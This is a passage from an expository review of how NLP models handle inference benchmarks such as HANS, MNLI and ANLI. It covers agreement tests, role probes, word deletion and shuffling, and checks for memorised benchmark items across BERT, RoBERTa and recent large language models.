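Models trained on QQP scored below 50% on PAWS, and pretraining brought no clear improvement, although RoBERTa does well on PAWS pairs after fine-tuning on such pairs. Tu and colleagues note that QQP contains only 247 PAWS-like pairs, and that PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS (20.7 words on average against 9.2) and have deeper syntax trees. When they trained models directly on each hard set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS reached about 90% only with the full set of nearly 12,000 examples, so more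 complicated exceptions evidently take more examples to learn.

### HANS results from 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuned BERT still does poorly on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned it in the standard way with ten seeds and got 84% accuracy on MNLI but 52% on HANS. BERT answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Those two HANS figures imply that it got only about 7% of the non-entailed pairs right.

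*UNMASK* (2026) reports almost the same baseline, 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, and tests a remedy that automatically searches the training data for cues, then trains BERT alongside a model that uses only those cues, so that BERT gains little by learning them too. Accuracy rose to 63.8% on HANS and from 9.5% to 54.3% on non-entailed overlap pairs, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. The result on non-entailed overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs, so it still depends heavily on chance.

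Large language models can answer HANS questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI, and larger models score higher. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%. The study also strengthened the attention heads that help the model process phrases such as "the banker who the tourists saw", where the object comes before its verb. Multiplying these heads' output by 1.5 raised the score to 54.9%. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that the model has some syntactic mechanisms that it underuses on this task.

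OpenAI's models did better. GPT-4 scored 65.1% on HANS and 80.1% on MNLI in *C2PO* (2025), and GPT-4o scored 82% and 91% in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. Different prompts may explain part of the gap between the two models. Both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what current systems can do. However, HANS has been public since 2019, and some of its pairs may have been in the models' pretraining data.

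Models have more trouble with several misleading cues at once than with one. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), three large language models scored much lower on test sets that combine three or five misleading cues than on HANS. Larger models did better, but even one with about 200 billion parameters did much worse than the researchers had hoped.

A higher HANS score can come from a surface cue. Min, Yang and Wein gave GPT-4o each sentence together with a graph of its meaning from an automatic parser. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between nearly identical sentences, which pushed GPT-4o towards answering "not entailed", and this happens to help on HANS. The model in *C2PO*, trained to resist cues, may be a similar case, with 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9%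 on MNLI.

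## Evidence that pretrained models represent grammar

The HANS results left open how much grammar BERT had learned in pretraining. A more direct way to find out is to test the pretrained network before fine-tuning, usually by having it fill in a blank, the task it was pretrained on.

### Choosing between a singular and a plural verb

In an agreement test, a network chooses the verb form that fits the subject, such as "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A system that relied on the nearest noun would choose "is". A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called a distracting noun. It makes the sentence a fair test of whether the network has identified the subject.

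Most sentences are too easy to test whether a model represents grammar. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong 0.83% of the time, but a version that saw only the nouns before the verb was wrong just 4% to 5% of the time. When four distracting nouns came between the subject and the verb, the error rate was 17.6% for the full LSTM and up to 84% for the noun-only version. Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse than the full LSTM. Even a billion-parameter LSTM from Google chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with a single distracting noun.

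A network might also get agreement right by using word meaning, since "bark" is more likely to go with "dogs" than with "neighbourhoods". In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue by replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Their more carefully tuned LSTM chose the right verb form in 81.0% of the ordinary English sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones.

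Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected BERT to do worse than an LSTM, which reads words in order. He blanked out the verb in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the correct and incorrect forms. Besides the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences, he used sentences that Marvin and Linzen (2018) had generated from templates and tested on an LSTM and people. The table gives the share of correct choices, with an example of each template construction and the tested verb in capitals.

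| Sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one distracting noun | 97% | 97% | 72% (Google's) | |
| Wikipedia, four distracting nouns | 97% | 96% | | |
| Nonsense | 83% | 80% | 74% | |
| The plate near the glasses BREAKS | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| The cat that chases the mice RUNS | 84% | 85% | 56% | 88% |
| The mouse that the cats chase RUNS | 89% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
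| The mouse that the cats CHASE runs | 95% | 99% | 84% | 78% |
| The boy knows the girls PLAY | 83% | 86% | 99% | 93% |

The two rows about the mouse and the cats are the most convincing. Always matching the verb to the first noun gives the right answer for "runs" and the wrong one for "chase", and always matching it to the nearest noun does the reverse. BERT gets both verbs right most of the time, so neither rule can explain its scores.

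The LSTM figures are only a rough comparison, because BERT also saw the words after the verb, which can reveal whether it should be singular or plural. Goldberg dropped sentences with "is" and "are" for that reason, but other hints may remain. BERT also learned from more text, including Wikipedia, the source of the first set of sentences. The nonsense sentences avoid the memorisation problem, but only 72 of the 383 contained a distracting noun. Still, it is hard to explain a gap of 25 points or more by these differences alone.

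The ability extends beyond English. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, collected nearly a million examples from 26 languages, covering agreement of nouns with verbs, determiners and two kinds of adjective. They blanked out the noun instead of the verb and set a stricter standard than Goldberg's. BERT had to give all the nouns with the right features (number, gender, case and person) a higher average probability than all the nouns with wrong ones, about 1,470 words in a typical example. It succeeded in 94.3% of cases, though accuracy was far lower in a few languages (never below 60%) and declined slightly as distance and distracting nouns increased. Some examples are easier than they look, because a French article, for instance, can reveal the number of a missing noun by itself.

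Models pretrained on shuffled text did little better than guessing on a similar English test, so BERT's success here seems to depend on pretraining on sentences with normal word order.

### Agreement in sentences that make no sense

Goldberg took the nonsense results as a sign of real syntactic generalisation. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion. They filled nine of the template constructions with random words of the right type, producing sentences such as "The passion that identifies the sellers binds". Each test set had 10,000 sentences, half singular and half plural.

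BERT-base handled subject-verb agreement nearly as well in nonsense sentences as in meaningful ones when nothing stood between subject and verb. With a distracting noun in between, its accuracy on nonsense sentences fell close to chance. It also did better on real Wikipedia sentences than on meaningful template sentences with the same structure, which suggests that it was partly recalling word sequences from pretraining.

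Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences. Changing the subject or the distracting noun had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell most when they changed the verb or the words next to it, even if those words belonged to a different clause and had no bearing on agreement. This suggests that BERT's agreement rule is tied to particular words and weakens when they are unfamiliar.

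The drop to chance is probably somewhat overstated. Two of the paper's sample sentences contain agreement errors. One lists "flows" as the correct verb for the plural subject "bombings", and another contains "the cage examine". Both come from constructions where BERT failed. If these mistakes are also in the test data, and not just misprints in the paper, some of BERT's answers were wrongly counted as errors. The sentences also stop at the verb, while Goldberg's continue past it and give BERT more context.

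Lasri and colleagues did not test people on their sentences, but Gulordava and colleagues had tested native Italian speakers on theirs. The speakers chose the right form 94.5% of the time in ordinary sentences and 88.4% in nonsense ones, compared with 92.1% and 85.5% for the LSTM. People therefore also rely on meaning to some extent, though their accuracy on nonsense sentences was still well above chance.

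### Who did what to whom

Knowing who did what to whom is closer to what a classifier needs than verb agreement is. But word order is seldom needed to work out, for example, that the chef chopped the onion. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, reduced clauses from real text to their verb, subject and object. They showed people these words in random order, without endings, and asked which noun was the doer. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. A neural network that did a similar task in 30 languages had a median accuracy of 87%.

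Word order or word endings were therefore necessary in at most 10% to 15% of these clauses. The clauses were harder than normal text in that they excluded pronouns such as "he" and "him", whose form distinguishes subject from object. But the task was only to identify one verb's subject and object, which is easier than recovering the many relations in a long sentence. This low percentage helps explain why shuffling words reduces a classifier's accuracy so little on average. A test drawn from ordinary text will contain few sentences where only the order shows who did what.

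Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore looked at the exceptions. They trained probes to tell from a single noun's vector in BERT-base whether the noun was a subject or an object, with one probe for each layer and one for the word embeddings before BERT adds position information. The training data were 864 subjects and 864 objects from parsed text.

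This last probe can use only the word itself. It learns, for example, that "chef" is usually a subject and "onion" an object. Papadimitriou and colleagues called a noun prototypical when this guess matched its actual role in the sentence. For prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. For other nouns, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the word's usual role, and only probes past about the middle of the network were accurate. Because prototypical nouns are much more common, average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer, which hides this change.

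Next, the researchers swapped the subject and object of real sentences, as in changing "The chef chopped the onion" to "The onion chopped the chef". Probes on the higher layers correctly classified the nouns as subject or object in both versions. The probes were not trained on swapped sentences, and they receive one vector at a time, so they cannot compare the positions of the noun and the verb. BERT's layers must have put that information into the noun's vector.

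A simpler explanation is that BERT only tracks whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence. To test this, the researchers trained and tested probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Early nouns stayed early, but accuracy on the non-prototypical nouns fell close to chance, which rules out rough position as the explanation. BERT could still be treating the noun just before the verb as the subject, since a shift of two places also disrupts that cue. That rule is usually enough for active English sentences, but it fails on passives, as fine-tuned BERT often did on HANS.

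GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, gave similar results. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that people also use word meaning to parse sentences, so the early layers' reliance on it is not a sign of a defect.

### Role reversal and negation

Knowing which noun is the subject is useful only if it changes what the model predicts will happen. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested this with sentences from experiments on people. She chose experiments in which an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word did not reflect some detail, such as who was serving whom, although people used that detail when they had time to fill in the blank. These details are easy to miss, which makes them a hard test for a model.

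One of Ettinger's test sets has pairs such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" exchanged. "Served" suits only the first. BERT-base gave the suitable word a higher probability in the right order than in the reversed one in 75.0% of cases, and BERT-large did so in 86.4%. Both models were clearly sensitive to the order, but the differences in probability were often tiny. When Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. By comparison, the share of people who chose the word differed between the two orders by 0.233 on average.

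The models' own predictions were also weak. The word most people chose was among BERT-large's top five in only 37.5% of the sentences. Its first prediction was "served" for both versions of the restaurant sentence. BERT-base predicted "killed" and "bitten" for what a bear had done to a girl and also for what a girl had done to a bear, though BERT-large did not. Ettinger interprets the results to mean that the models distinguish the two orders but have too little information about what waitresses, customers and bears typically do. That seems right for BERT-large, but BERT-base's errors could equally come from using the nouns and making little use of their roles.

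In another set, a short story leads up to a missing word. For instance, the missing word after "He caught the pass and scored another touchdown" is the name of a game. BERT-large's first guess was right in 35.3% of the 34 items, but in only 17.4% on average when Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence. Many of the items it still got right after shuffling contained a revealing word such as "touchdown" or "checkmate". BERT therefore used word order in this small test, but also relied on keywords.

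Negation produced the starkest failure:

| Sentence | More probable word is the true one, BERT-base | More probable word is the true one, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a (bird / tree) | 100% | 100% |
| A robin is not a (bird / tree) | 0% | 0% |

Adding "not" never changed which of two candidate words BERT gave the higher probability. But on a few sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", BERT-large always gave the true ending the higher probability. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more frequent in the training text.

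But the 0% score doesn't prove that BERT has no representation of "not". BERT learned to predict what people write, and people almost never write that a robin is not a tree. "Bird" may well be the more likely word after "A robin is not a", even though it makes the sentence false, because the few people who write such a sentence are probably correcting someone. The score does show that training a network to fill in blanks does little to teach it how negation changes the truth of a sentence. When such a network is fine-tuned on MNLI, it can easily pick up the negation cue without learning what the "not" applies to.

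### Word order and word endings in five languages

Russian and German mark who did what partly by word endings, so a network that had learned grammar in general might still use the endings when the word order is lost. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested this on mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that fill in blanks, without fine-tuning them. They hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and then altered the rest of the sentence. The table shows how often XLM-R recovered the exact word.

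| Language | Normal text | All words shuffled | Only content words shuffled | Linked words swapped | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 33.3% |

In the fifth column, the researchers swapped words with their grammatical dependents, such as a verb with its object. In the last column, they replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book", and accepted the dictionary form of the hidden word as the answer.

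Full shuffling eliminated nearly all accuracy in every language, and Russian's word endings did not prevent this. Removing the endings reduced accuracy substantially in Russian, German and Spanish, less in English, and not at all in Chinese, whose words hardly change form. Results for mBERT were similar. Even when Feldman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five, accuracy on shuffled text never exceeded 7%.

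The drop is so large partly because of how the test works. Shuffling moves the blank along with the other words, so its new neighbours no longer indicate even whether a noun or a verb is missing, and recovering one exact word is far harder than choosing among three labels. Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge that their changes make the text badly formed as well as unordered, so they can't separate the two effects. The changes also differ in severity. Replacing words with dictionary forms altered 19% of the English words and 56% of the Russian ones, so the comparison does not show that order matters more than endings in Russian.

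When the words are out of order, XLM-R keeps about 2% of its English accuracy at filling in blanks, while RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned for classification on MNLI, keeps more than half of its above-chance accuracy. These are different models and very different tasks, but the gap suggests that a network of this type can be highly sensitive to word order in the task it was pretrained for and much less so after it is fine-tuned as a classifier.

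### Having a feature and preferring it

A network encodes a feature, such as which noun is the subject, if a probe or a word-prediction test can recover it. Probes and agreement tests don't show that a classifier uses the feature, meaning that changing the feature changes the label. In fine-tuning data, a grammatical rule and a superficial one often fit the labels equally well.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, giving 20 tasks with two labels each. The grammatical features are whether the main verb ends in "-ing", whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, and whether it is like "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue is likely to sleep". ("Eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes the possibility that she will sleep.) The surface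 features are whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, and has its words capitalised like a title.

In one task, every training sentence with an "-ing" main verb also contained "the", and no other training sentence did, so a classifier could get every label right by learning either the grammatical rule or the surface rule. In the test sentences, "the" appeared only where the main verb did not end in "-ing", so the two rules gave opposite answers. The researchers scored each classifier by the Matthews correlation between its answers and those of the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means that it always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means that it always followed the surface rule. Training and test sentences came from different templates, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

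They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. To check that a model encoded a feature, they fine-tuned it on a control task where only that feature predicted the label, and they excluded any model that scored below 0.7. In other versions of the 20 tasks, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. The study took 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total.

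| Pretraining text | Rule adopted when both fit | Exceptions needed to tip it towards grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | more than 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | often grammatical, often surface | 0.1% or less |

Most models passed most of the controls, even with little pretraining, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective and "eager" features. The models therefore learned to recognise most of the features early, but needed hundreds or thousands of times more text before they favoured them. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that extra pretraining here mainly teaches models which features matter.

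How much the models relied on a surface feature depended heavily on the feature. Most ignored sentence length even when no training examples contradicted it, but it was very hard to train them not to rely on title-style capitals. Only RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammatical rule when the competing cue was the presence of "the", even though that cue predicted every training label.

The main weakness is the last row. RoBERTa-base was trained on more text than the billion-word models, but also on news and web pages, which theirs did not include, and there is only one RoBERTa-base model. The study therefore can't show where between 1 billion and 30 billion words the change happens, or how much of it comes from the variety of the text. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, which is within that range.

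About 0.2% of MNLI training pairs clearly break the word-overlap rule. In these artificial tasks, that share of exceptions would usually be enough for RoBERTa-base to adopt the grammatical rule. Yet the same model, fine-tuned on MNLI, still got about a quarter of HANS wrong. Warstadt and colleagues expect such a gap. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world together, and a network probably needs much more text to learn to favour that combination than to favour an "-ing" ending.

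## Removing words from inference benchmarks, from BERT to the models of 2026

Shuffling keeps every word, so a reader can sometimes rebuild the original sentence. Deleting words makes that much harder. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) used a part-of-speech tagger to delete every word of one class, such as the nouns, from both sentences of each MNLI pair. One premise became "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis became "Every single is a".

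BERT-base, fine-tuned on normal MNLI pairs, labelled 83.7% of the normal test pairs correctly and 69.8% of the pairs without nouns. Removing nouns from the fine-tuning data as well raised the second score to 73.4%. Talman and colleagues concluded that BERT must be using cues that survive the deletion, because what remains makes almost no sense. Some pairs do keep enough meaning for a person to label them correctly too. For example, "Not all are" and "every single is" contradict each other whatever the missing nouns were. But BERT also correctly labelled "The, or Where the?" as entailing "The of saving", although no reader could work out that relation from the remaining words.

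Deleting the adverbs lowered the score by 11.3 points, almost as much as deleting the nouns (13.9 points), although the test set has more than four times as many nouns. This is probably because the tagger counts "not" and "never" as adverbs. Negation is a cue in MNLI, but it is also part of a sentence's meaning, so the drop is consistent both with BERT understanding the sentences and with BERT exploiting surface cues.

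The losses were much larger on ANLI. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on ANLI and three other inference datasets, fell from 73.8% accuracy on the first round to 43.7% when the nouns were removed and 35.5%, close to chance, when the words were shuffled. The way people wrote ANLI probably explains some of this. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each writer a premise and a target label and showed them the probabilities a model assigned to their hypothesis. The writer kept trying until the model was wrong or the attempts ran out, and other people then checked the label. A hypothesis whose label could be predicted from a simple cue would seldom have fooled the model. RoBERTa scored between 43% and 50% on the three rounds when it saw only the hypotheses, against 60% on MNLI.

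*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base. The figures are for a model fine-tuned on normal text. They are accuracies, except for CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) and STS-B (correlation with human scores × 100).

| Task | Normal text | Nouns deleted | Verbs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
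| SST-2 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| MNLI | 87.9 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 72.6 | 86.0 |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| RTE | 70.0 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| STS-B | 90.1 | 56.1 | 85.5 |
| CoLA | 64.0 | 17.8 | 4.3 |

The two tasks that held up best still had useful words in them. Of the noun-less MRPC pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, 76% still contained a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other. A sentiment dictionary found the right sentiment in 383 of the 761 noun-less reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly. One of these reviews, "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding", still reads as praise. RoBERTa might also have guessed the missing words, since it was pretrained to fill in blanks. When Talman and colleagues tested this on MRPC, RoBERTa recovered a missing noun 34.1% of the time with the other nouns present but only 14.7% of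 the time with them removed, so guessing can explain at most a small part of the result.

### Memorised items or surviving cues

All of this work used encoders fine-tuned on the task. Large language models usually answer without fine-tuning, and their pretraining text may include the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore asked which of two explanations would account for a large language model still labeling damaged MNLI pairs correctly.

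The model might have memorised the item and recognised it from the remaining words. If so, accuracy should fall less on items that appear in its pretraining text than on items that do not, and it should fall least on the benchmarks most likely to have leaked. Or the model might be using cues that remain after the words are removed, such as a negation in the hypothesis. Accuracy should then fall least on items that a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, whether or not the model has seen them, and this advantage should disappear when the cue words are removed too.

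It is reasonable to suspect that models have memorised some benchmark questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and estimates that this raised accuracy by roughly three to five points. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that removing items that overlapped with the model's training text hardly changed most benchmark scores.

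Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models. Four have downloadable weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. The other four run on a provider's servers: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. They gave each model the premise and hypothesis and asked for a one-word answer: entailment, neutral or contradiction. They also ran fine-tuned encoders, and their rerun of the earlier MNLI experiments with BERT and RoBERTa came within 0.6 points of every published score they checked.

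### Measuring what survives

Their measure of retention is

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

where s_clean is the score on normal text, s_pert the score on the altered text and c the accuracy of random guessing.

RoBERTa-base scores 87.8% on normal MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns. Guessing among the three labels would score 33.3%, so the model keeps R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%, of its above-chance accuracy. On RTE the same kind of network falls by a similar number of points, from 70.8% to 54.0%, but RTE has two labels, so guessing would score 50%. There R = 100 × (54.0 − 50) / (70.8 − 50), or 19%.

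Dividing by the above-chance score magnifies small differences in accuracy when that score is low. The RoBERTa-large that Nie and colleagues trained is only about 11 points above chance on the third round of ANLI, so a one-point change in accuracy there changes retention by about nine points. This is a good reason to average the three rounds, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do.

Prompted models need a further correction, because damaged text pushes them towards a single answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% or more of the items on MNLI, on RTE and on the first round of ANLI. Accuracy then falls even if the model's scores still separate the labels. Centred accuracy removes the constant preference:

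centred score (item, answer) = score (item, answer) − average score of that answer over all items

Each answer's score is centred by subtracting its average over the test set, and the prediction is the answer with the highest centred score. In an invented example, "neutral" averages −0.2 over a damaged test set, "entailment" −2.5 and "contradiction" −3.0, and one item scores −0.5, −1.1 and −3.0. The raw prediction for that item is "neutral". Its centred scores are −0.3, +1.4 and 0, so the centred prediction is "entailment", which scored much higher on this item than it usually does. The calculation doesn't use the correct labels.

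DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of normal MNLI items and to 87% of items with the nouns removed. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. The centred figure is the better estimate of how much information about the label the model still extracts, but the raw figure is closer to what a user would see. Someone who sends DeepSeek a single pair without nouns gets the raw answer.

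### MNLI against ANLI

The table gives retention. The RoBERTa row uses RoBERTa-base for MNLI and Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa-large for ANLI. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds, and a dash means no figure is available.

| System | MNLI, nouns deleted | ANLI, nouns deleted | MNLI, words shuffled | ANLI, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% | – | – |
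| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 52% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 46% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 32% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% | – | – |

Without nouns, the systems that answer directly have a retention of 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size makes little difference to retention. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one scores ten points higher on normal ANLI pairs, but their retention differs by only two points on MNLI and five on ANLI. When the shuffle keeps runs of three words together, retention for the six models with available figures is 50% to 72% on MNLI and 19% to 44% on ANLI.

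The low end of the MNLI range is probably too low. Mistral Large 3 returned no scores for its answers, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could use only its raw accuracy, which was 36%. The same kind of answer bias that cut DeepSeek's figure to 22% may also have lowered Mistral's.

Giving the models five worked examples without nouns did not help them adapt. OLMo 3 32B stayed at 72% on MNLI whether or not its examples had nouns. But RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% after fine-tuning on data without nouns.

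The contrast between the two datasets may not come from cues alone. With the numbers deleted, the downloadable models kept 96% to 98% on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. Nie and colleagues had found that 38% of the examples they analysed from ANLI's first round, and 32% from its second, depend on numbers, dates or ages. ANLI premises are also short passages, often about a named person or place, so some of the loss from deleting nouns must come from removing facts that the questions ask about. That loss would occur even if neither dataset contained any cues.

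Grok 4.7 is the exception. It did better on normal ANLI pairs (77.9%) than on normal MNLI pairs (71.8%), and it kept about the same share of its performance on each without nouns. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only the first 400 items of each task, and the sampling error on its MNLI retention is roughly 13 points either way. It also returned only raw answers, without scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's claim that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI doesn't hold for Mistral Large 3, the only other model without answer scores, which kept 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. That makes Grok look like less of an outlier, and one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning made the difference.

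### Three checks for memorised items

The check that needs the least access to a model is to hide a word in a test question and ask the model for it, as Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. In "Where did [blank] cookies originate?", the word could be "chocolate chip" or "yellow", so a model that answers "fortune" may have seen the question. (It may also just know that people argue about where fortune cookies come from.) Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran this test on Qwen3.8-27B, which recovered the exact word in 43% to 70% of cases on the tasks with two texts. Most of that was copying, since the hidden word often appeared in the other text. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered 23% to 35%, including 29% on MNLI and 27% to 34% on the ANLI rounds.

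Another check looks at how surprising a text is to the model. Jingyang Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Min-K%++*, proposed a score for each token that, as *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets it out, is

score(x_t) = [log p(x_t | earlier tokens) − μ] / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of the next token under the model's own predictions, and σ is the spread around that average. A text's score is the average over its least likely tokens, because text that a model has learned from should contain fewer tokens to which the model gives very low probability. OLMo 3 32B gave its highest scores to the first two ANLI rounds (−1.07 and −1.03) and gave MNLI −1.88. Qwen3.8-27B gave nearly the same score to all three.

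The most direct check is to search the pretraining text, which is possible for OLMo because its data are public. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts exact word sequences in trillions of tokens, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used it to look for runs of 13 tokens from each item. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, 71% from its second and only 21% of MNLI's. They found almost no long hypotheses, with 18 of 448 from MNLI and 18 of 719 from ANLI. The first two ANLI rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, so OLMo was evidently trained on the source passages but not on the test items. This also explains the high surprise scores.

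Performance collapses only on ANLI, the dataset where it should hold up if familiarity protected a model against missing words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items whose premises were and were not in the OLMo data within each dataset, for four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Of these 80 comparisons, seven had a 95% interval that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about four, and the seven pointed in both directions.

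I would put less weight on this null result than on the other evidence, because a premise does not contain the label.

A model trained on the Wikipedia passage would still have to work out whether the hypothesis followed from it. Items whose hypotheses appear in the data would be a better test, but there were too few to compare. Exact matching also misses reworded or reformatted copies, and Deng and colleagues found contaminated items that it had missed. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection methods and found that some of their assumptions fail in practice.

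### Items that the hypothesis gives away

To test the other explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. It correctly labelled 54.3% of MNLI and about 42% to 43% of each ANLI round. They then compared how much accuracy the language models lost on the items the classifier got right (the easy ones) and on the rest (the hard ones).

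On MNLI, the three language models with the highest retention lost less on the easy items than on the hard ones. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points when the premise was missing. The differences were smaller for OLMo 3 7B and, without nouns, for Qwen3.8-27B (2.0 points). But when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes "not", "no" and "never" along with all other function words, the models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items.

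Deleting the adverbs, which include "not" and "never", gave a similar result. It was the only deletion that clearly hurt results on MNLI more than on ANLI. The four downloadable models kept 73% to 77% on MNLI and 82% to 84% on ANLI.

Surviving cues explain the other models' results less well. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns, the opposite of what such cues should produce, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that the models hosted by providers, whose training data are secret, may have memorised MNLI. These models may also use cues that the simple classifier misses, such as the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

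The hypothesis alone also helps models on ANLI. With the premise deleted, GPT-4o kept 26% of its performance on MNLI and 37% on ANLI, and Muse Glimmer kept 17% and 32%. For five of the six models with full figures, deleting the whole ANLI premise reduced performance less than deleting the nouns from both the premise and the hypothesis. One possible reason is that ANLI hypotheses often concern real people and places, so a model may already know whether they are true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that earlier models predicted entailment more often when they judged the hypothesis to be a known fact, even with an unrelated premise.

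### New items that no model had seen

The best evidence comes from 368 new premise-hypothesis pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's pretraining data. Two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, the models followed the instructions written for MNLI's crowd workers and saw examples from its training set. For the cue-free style, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

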